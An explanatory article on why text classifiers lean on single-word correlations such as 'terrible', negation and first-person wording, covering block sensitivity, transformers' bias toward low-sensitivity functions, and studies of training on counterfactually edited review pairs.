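
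## Why models lean on single words, and whether training on edited pairs helps

A few strong words can label most reviews correctly, so training does little to teach a classifier when those words mislead. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, with the invented word counts below. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative counts, which is how much the word would add to the logit if a classifier used only that word.

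| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share negative | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 5 | 95 | 95% | −2.94 |
| horror | 40 | 60 | 60% | −0.41 |
| film | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0 |

A classifier that calls all 100 reviews containing "terrible" negative gets 95 of them right. The other five might say "not terrible" or praise a film about a terrible war. Classifying those five correctly would raise accuracy on the whole set by only 0.25 percentage points. "Horror" only names a genre, but it also helps predict the label because the horror films in this set happened to get worse reviews. Training adjusts a network to predict labels, and for that purpose "terrible" and "horror" differ only in how strongly they correlate with the label.

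Negators correlate with labels too. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports a negation in 64% of negative Amazon reviews but only 30% of positive ones. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, 68% of reviews containing a negation are negative. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by treating "not" as a mildly negative word, which is wrong for "not bad".

### Is "terrible" evidence or a shortcut?

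Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that all correlations between single words and labels are suspect if the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. In their ideal dataset, every word occurs equally often with each label. "Amazing" would then predict nothing by itself, and a classifier could succeed only by combining it with its context.

Real datasets fall short of this because of how people choose and write texts. To model the effect, imagine 100 texts that contain "amazing", half of them positive. Someone collecting the texts discards each negative one with probability r. The share of positive texts among those left is

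50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is 67%, and if r is 0.9, it is 91%. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share above 50% and makes small correlations easier to detect. For example, a word with 52% of its occurrences in positive texts is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 occurrences and 4 after 10,000.

Networks also pick up these weaker correlations. Gardner and colleagues took a network trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another and fed it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words most correlated with it and the 50 least correlated. The network gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most correlated words, which included ordinary words such as "for" and "there". For a second network, trained on about a hundredth as much data, the difference was only 2 points. Single words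 are very unnatural inputs, so the test shows that the network associates certain words with labels, but not how much this matters in full sentences.

The obvious objection is that "terrible" is real evidence of a bad review. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) classes "amazing" as a genuine feature of positive sentiment, although it misleads under negation or sarcasm. The paper also extends Gardner and colleagues' argument from single words to some combinations of words. "Not good" would then be suspect too, since it misleads in "not good but superb", and a dataset cleared of every such pattern would leave a classifier little to learn from. Gardner and colleagues concede that it is sensible to use "amazing" if a system's only job is to classify reviews accurately.

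*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that correlation is also a poor test of whether a word matters. A word such as "horror" can correlate with the label even though changing it would not change the label. Conversely, if a dataset had equal numbers of "not good" and "not bad", "not" would be uncorrelated with the label, yet adding or removing it would reverse the sentiment. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the subject to pick out the harmful correlations.

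That knowledge is easy to apply to sentiment. Changing "terrible" to "superb" should usually change the label, but changing "horror" to "comedy" should not, so a classifier should use "terrible" and ignore "horror". Relying on "terrible" is a mistake only when the classifier gives it the same weight after "not".

### Klein's test with negation and first-person wording

Klein's experiment tests the data explanation directly by varying only how strongly a wording correlates with sentiment in training. Klein fed short Amazon reviews to two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and averaged each model's internal vectors over the tokens. The classifiers were weighted sums of the resulting numbers, trained to separate negative reviews from positive ones. Klein left the language models unchanged.

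The experiment used two unwanted attributes, negation and first-person wording such as "I" or "my". First-person wording appears in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones, so it has almost no natural connection with sentiment. Klein resampled the training reviews to create a connection. In the most correlated sets, 90% of negative reviews and 10% of positive reviews had the attribute. In the decorrelated sets, half the reviews of each kind had it.

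Accuracy doesn't show whether a readout also depends on an attribute such as negation. Let T be 1 for a negative review and 0 for a positive one, and let N be 1 if the review contains a negation and 0 otherwise. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every negative review above every positive one, but adding a negation without changing the review's sentiment raises only the second score.

Klein therefore measured the effect of edits. A language model added or removed the attribute while trying to preserve the meaning, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails" or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". Two language models then judged the edits, and Klein kept the 834 negation edits and 736 first-person edits that both accepted. The result is

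shift = average change in score towards the label that went with the attribute in training / gap between the average scores of negative and positive reviews

A shift of 1 would mean the edit moved the score by as much as the typical difference between a positive and a negative review. The table gives medians over readouts whose accuracy was close to the best, and each range covers both language models.

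| Attribute | Shift after correlated training | Increase over decorrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| First-person wording | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.16 |

Adding "I" to a review moved its sentiment score by roughly an eighth to a sixth of the class gap. The training sample must be the cause, because nothing in ordinary English would lead a model to treat "I" as negative. After decorrelated training, the average shift for the most accurate readouts stayed within 0.08 of zero for both attributes.

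Negation looks much less harmful than first-person wording in the middle column, but their increases in the last column are closer. The columns differ because negation edits had a small effect in the opposite direction after decorrelated training, mostly when the edit removed a negation. Klein suggests that removing a negation sometimes strengthened the opinion. "Bad" is harsher than "not good", so a more negative score for the edited review would be correct.

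Further checks support this explanation. Two other language models reread 50 of the accepted negation edits. One judged 12% of them faulty and the other 22%, meaning that the edit had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. One edit replaced "one-of-a-kind" with the weaker "not ordinary". The negation figures therefore include correct responses to a changed opinion as well as reliance on "not". The first-person figures are less affected, with 2% to 14% of edits judged faulty.

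After correlated training, the first-person shift ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 among Gemma readouts whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. In a separate test on restaurant reviews, the readout was meant to score the service, but rewriting only the comments about food moved its score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the class gap in Qwen. Food and service sentiment often go together in real reviews, so a classifier trained on them to score service can end up scoring food instead.

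A developer can find better readouts without editing any reviews. Klein tested the readouts only on reviews that broke the training pattern, such as negative reviews without "I" and positive reviews with it, and chose the one that did best. For Qwen, this lowered the first-person shift from 0.17 to 0.11. The shift fell to 0.07 when the candidates included readouts from which Klein had removed the direction associated with the attribute. Neither choice reduced accuracy much.

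These were simple readouts of fairly small models, not the labels the models would produce if prompted to classify a review. The 90% correlation for first-person wording is also far stronger than in real reviews. The experiment shows how a correlation in training data affects a sentiment score, but not how large the effect is in a commercial classifier.

### Block sensitivity

Many different classifiers can fit the same training data, so the result also depends on which of them a network learns most easily. One relevant property is sensitivity, which is how many separate parts of a text could each change the output. For a function of n yes/no inputs, the sensitivity at a given input is the number of positions where flipping the value changes the result. A function that checks whether the number of yes values is even has the highest possible sensitivity, n, because flipping any value changes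 the result.

Words aren't yes/no values, and most random replacements produce nonsense. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted the idea to text as block sensitivity:

1. Divide the words of text x into groups P₁, …, Pₖ that do not overlap.
2. For each group, replace its words with likely alternatives, leave all other words as they are, and record the output f, which runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).
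3. Calculate the variance of f for each group and add up the variances.
4. Repeat for every way of dividing the text and take the largest total.

As a formula:

bs(f, x) = max over divisions of Σᵢ Var(f(X), where X differs from x only in group Pᵢ)

Each group can add at most 1, which happens when half its replacements make the text fully positive and the other half make it fully negative. If nine in ten replacements make the text fully positive and the rest make it fully negative, the group adds 0.36.

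In practice, the researchers used one model to suggest ten replacements for each group of words and RoBERTa to score the results. They tried only some of the possible groups. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" had a block sensitivity of 0.93. Replacing one adjective hardly mattered, because the likely replacements next to "gorgeous" and "seductive" were also positive. Only a change to nearly the whole phrase reversed the label. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88 and had three separate groups of words that could each reverse the label. Replacing "funny" with "bleak" reversed it, as did replacing "behavior" with "movies".

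Sentiment ranked near the bottom of the 15 tasks Hahn and colleagues compared. Most sentences in the sentiment and other simple classification sets scored below three. Tasks that require reasoning, such as deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, had the highest averages. The sentiment values were similar whether people or RoBERTa labelled the altered texts, with a correlation of 0.85.

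Low block sensitivity means that several parts of a text usually point to the same label, so a classifier can misread one of them and still be right. A simple model that averages word vectors tended to improve less on guessing in tasks with higher block sensitivity (correlation −0.71). RoBERTa showed no clear relation across tasks. Within the film-review sentences, however, even RoBERTa was less accurate on those with high block sensitivity, which tend to mix positive and negative phrases.

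Block sensitivity counts only likely replacements, so it can be low even if an unusual edit would reverse the sentiment. "A boring, witty, seductive movie" hardly affects the average because few people would write it. Minimal pairs often use these unusual versions, which partly explains why a classifier can do well on ordinary reviews and badly on edited ones.

### Why transformers favour low sensitivity

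Highly sensitive functions are hard for transformers to learn, although transformers can represent them. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the way attention combines tokens. They use average sensitivity, which is the mean of the ordinary sensitivity over all possible strings of n values.

| Function | What it reports | Average sensitivity |
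|---|---|---|
| PARITY | whether the number of ones is even | n |
| MAJORITY | whether more than half the values are ones | roughly proportional to √n |
| FIRST | the first value | 1 |

Attention takes a weighted average over the tokens. If it spreads its weight evenly over n tokens, changing one of them moves the average by about 1/n. For PARITY, that change must reverse the answer, so the network has to amplify the small movement greatly. It can do this through layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its numbers and so magnifies small differences when the spread is close to zero.

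The same amplification magnifies small errors in the network's weights. Hahn and Rofin measure this as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the weights. For long inputs and a wide enough network, they prove that, apart from a small correction,

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / (2n)

For PARITY the right-hand side is one half, so on long strings even a tiny change in the weights alters the answers substantially. For FIRST it shrinks towards zero. Because training moves the weights in small steps, it is unlikely to find a solution as isolated as the one for PARITY, and it tends to produce a less sensitive function that also fits the training examples.

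Transformers learn FIRST well even though it depends entirely on one value, so a preference for low sensitivity doesn't require spreading the decision evenly over all the words. A classifier that relies only on the word "terrible" would also have low sensitivity, which fits the tendency to lean on single words. But a rule such as "positive if 'good' appears, unless 'not' comes before it" has fairly low sensitivity too. Under this theory, transformers could therefore still learn negation, but they may learn a simpler rule instead if the data allow it.

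The proof in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) has a similar limit. It shows that, for long enough inputs, transformers with random starting weights almost always have some strings on which no single change affects the output. By that reasoning, transformers shouldn't be able to learn FIRST, since changing the first value always changes the answer, yet they learn it at practical lengths. Film-review sentences are short, so results about very long inputs are at best a rough guide. Hahn and Rofin also found that their limit disappears when a model can write out intermediate steps, as many prompted language models now do.

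The preference for low sensitivity matters most where the training data don't show how changing one feature affects the label, and ordinary data rarely show this. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible texts, each with 20 neighbours that differ in one feature. In a random sample of 1,000, only about one text in 50 would have a neighbour in the sample. Real reviews are not random combinations, but a review and its minimally edited version almost never both occur. Gardner and colleagues point out that edited examples fill this gap by giving the network both versions with their labels.

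### Training on edited reviews

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected such examples for film reviews. They paid workers 65 cents to revise a review so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives, while others changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" or put the praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. The final set had 1,707 training reviews and 488 test reviews, each with a revised version. Researchers call this combination of original and revised reviews counterfactually augmented data.

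In the invented counts at the start, "horror" appears in 40 positive and 60 negative reviews. If workers rewrite each review to reverse its label but leave "horror" in place, the word appears in 100 of each and no longer predicts the label. "Terrible" still predicts a negative review because workers remove it when they make a negative review positive. Kaushik and colleagues observed this in a linear model, which adds up word weights. "Horror", "script" and "minutes" were among its strongest signs of a negative review after training on the originals, but not after training on both versions.

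The table gives accuracy on the original and revised test reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear model, original | Linear model, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
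| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which have the same number of training reviews. Replacing half the originals with revised versions raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews by 9.0 points and lowered it on originals by 1.7. That loss is about eight of the 488 test reviews and could be due to chance. Training BERT on a much larger set of 19,000 originals helped less, bringing its accuracy on revised reviews to only 88.3%.

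BERT also improved on unedited texts. Training on both versions, rather than on 3,400 originals, raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

Part of the gain on revised reviews may come from learning how the workers edit. BERT distinguished original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the revisions had a recognisable style. Most revisions also changed several phrases, so high accuracy on them, as on the larger edits in a contrast set, doesn't prove that a classifier would respond to a single "not".

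### Why the gains were smaller elsewhere

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. It found that adding edited examples to the training data helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult test sets. So if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is little reason to collect edits instead.

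Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on edits can do harm. The process that cancels "horror" cancels every word that editors leave alone, including useful ones. Consider an invented pair:

- "The food was good and the waiter smiled" (positive)
- "The food was bad and the waiter smiled" (negative)

"Smiled" appears once with each label, so a model trained on such edited pairs learns to ignore it. In ordinary reviews, smiling waiters go with positive labels because smiling is a sign of good service. A model trained on those reviews might classify "The waiter smiled all evening" as positive, while the model trained on pairs has learned to rely only on "good" and "bad".

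Joshi and He also analyzed a simple linear model with three kinds of cue: valid cues that editors change, valid cues that they leave alone, and misleading cues. A model trained on the edits cannot distinguish the second kind from the third. Under their assumptions, training on edits gives a larger error than training on ordinary data if the edited cues carry less than about 77% of the valid signal, so editing only the most obvious cue may not be enough.

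They then trained RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time and tested it on others, again on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Every training set had 1,400 examples.

| Training data | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on word replacements | Accuracy on negation edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
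| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on negation edits by more than 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category, hurt accuracy less. Models trained on more types of edit also did better on a different dataset, even with the same number of examples.

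Edited data may have worked better for sentiment partly because the edits were varied. Kaushik and colleagues' workers used at least eight kinds of edit, and when two of them revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average. A long review also offers many places to edit. Developers who generate pairs by inserting "not" everywhere would lose this variety, and their model could learn to treat "not" itself as the sign of a negative review.

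### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write edits far more cheaply than people can. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini reverse the sentiment of the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues used. They also made copies of the reviews with unimportant words blanked out, keeping the original labels. In addition to the usual training objective, they trained the network to move its vector for each review closer to the blanked copy's vector and further from the reversed copy's. The table gives the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model.

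| Added training data | Original reviews | Human-edited reviews | Yelp | Film-review sentences | Food reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 79.4% | 95.2% | 73.0% |
| Random small edits, same label | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Human edits, opposite label | 93.2% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 88.7% | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| SALAD | 93.8% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.4% |

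SALAD did best on three of the four outside datasets, and on Yelp it came within half a point of the best result in the table. Its improvement can't be credited to the machine-written edits alone, because the blanked copies and the extra training objective changed too.

The second row is a problem for the usual account of why edited pairs help. The method used there randomly swaps, inserts and deletes words and replaces some with synonyms, without trying to change the sentiment. Training on these random edits worked better than training on human edits on all four outside datasets. Human edits were better only on reviews edited by the same group of workers. Much of the benefit on new kinds of text may therefore come from more varied training data, while the benefit of opposite labels shows up mainly on edited pairs. There is also less room for improvement now, since this RoBERTa model got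 92.3% of the edited reviews right without any added data.

Training on edited pairs seems to help more when the edits are validated first. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested edits that change the sentiment towards one feature of a product or business. Training on edits from a plain prompt raised accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, while training on validated edits raised it to 74.6%. On the ordinary test, the validated edits raised accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%.

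Outside sentiment, the results are mixed. *Macro* (2026) tested two multilingual classification datasets. Edits that a model wrote in one step lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%, and only edits from a model specially trained to write them helped on both. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that machine-written edits generally made models more robust on one of those datasets but less robust on English sentence pairs. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) reports substantial gains from edits that a language model revises repeatedly, using feedback that includes the classifier's confidence and attributions.

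Methods of this kind can mislabel edited sentences, a risk that human editing largely avoids. They often count an edit as successful when a model's predicted label changes, but a change as trivial as "film" to "films" can flip a prediction. If such a sentence entered the training data with the new label, the classifier would learn its own mistake. A person, or at least a separate model, needs to confirm that the sentiment changed.

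### Edits that keep the label or change it only slightly

In Kaushik and colleagues' pairs, the label always changes, so the classifier never learns which edits it should ignore. Gardner and colleagues calculate that the edits used to build a dataset should instead change the label about half the time, whichever word they touch. Their proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which real edits are not, so they offer the figure as a guideline. In the film-review edits they examined, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many single-word correlations as the originals. In a set of edited yes/no questions, where edits to a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, most of the correlations disappeared.

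Adding only label-preserving edits would create the opposite problem. Certified training and the one-word defence of Xu and colleagues both train a classifier to keep its label after a word is replaced, which can make it ignore changes that matter. A balanced set would also include edits that change the label, pairing "terrible" with "superb" as well as "awful", and "good" with "not good" as well as "fine".

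A classifier needs training data with more than two labels to learn how to treat words that change only the strength of an opinion. One of Kaushik and colleagues' workers made a positive review negative partly by changing "more and more intriguing" to "only slightly more intriguing". The change suits the new review, but a classifier trained on many such pairs could learn that "slightly" is a negative word, as it could with "supposed to be". For readers, most downtoners and hedges move an opinion modestly towards neutral. To teach a classifier to do the same, the pairs would need to be labelled with readers' ratings, so that "fairly good" could score lower than "good" and still be positive.
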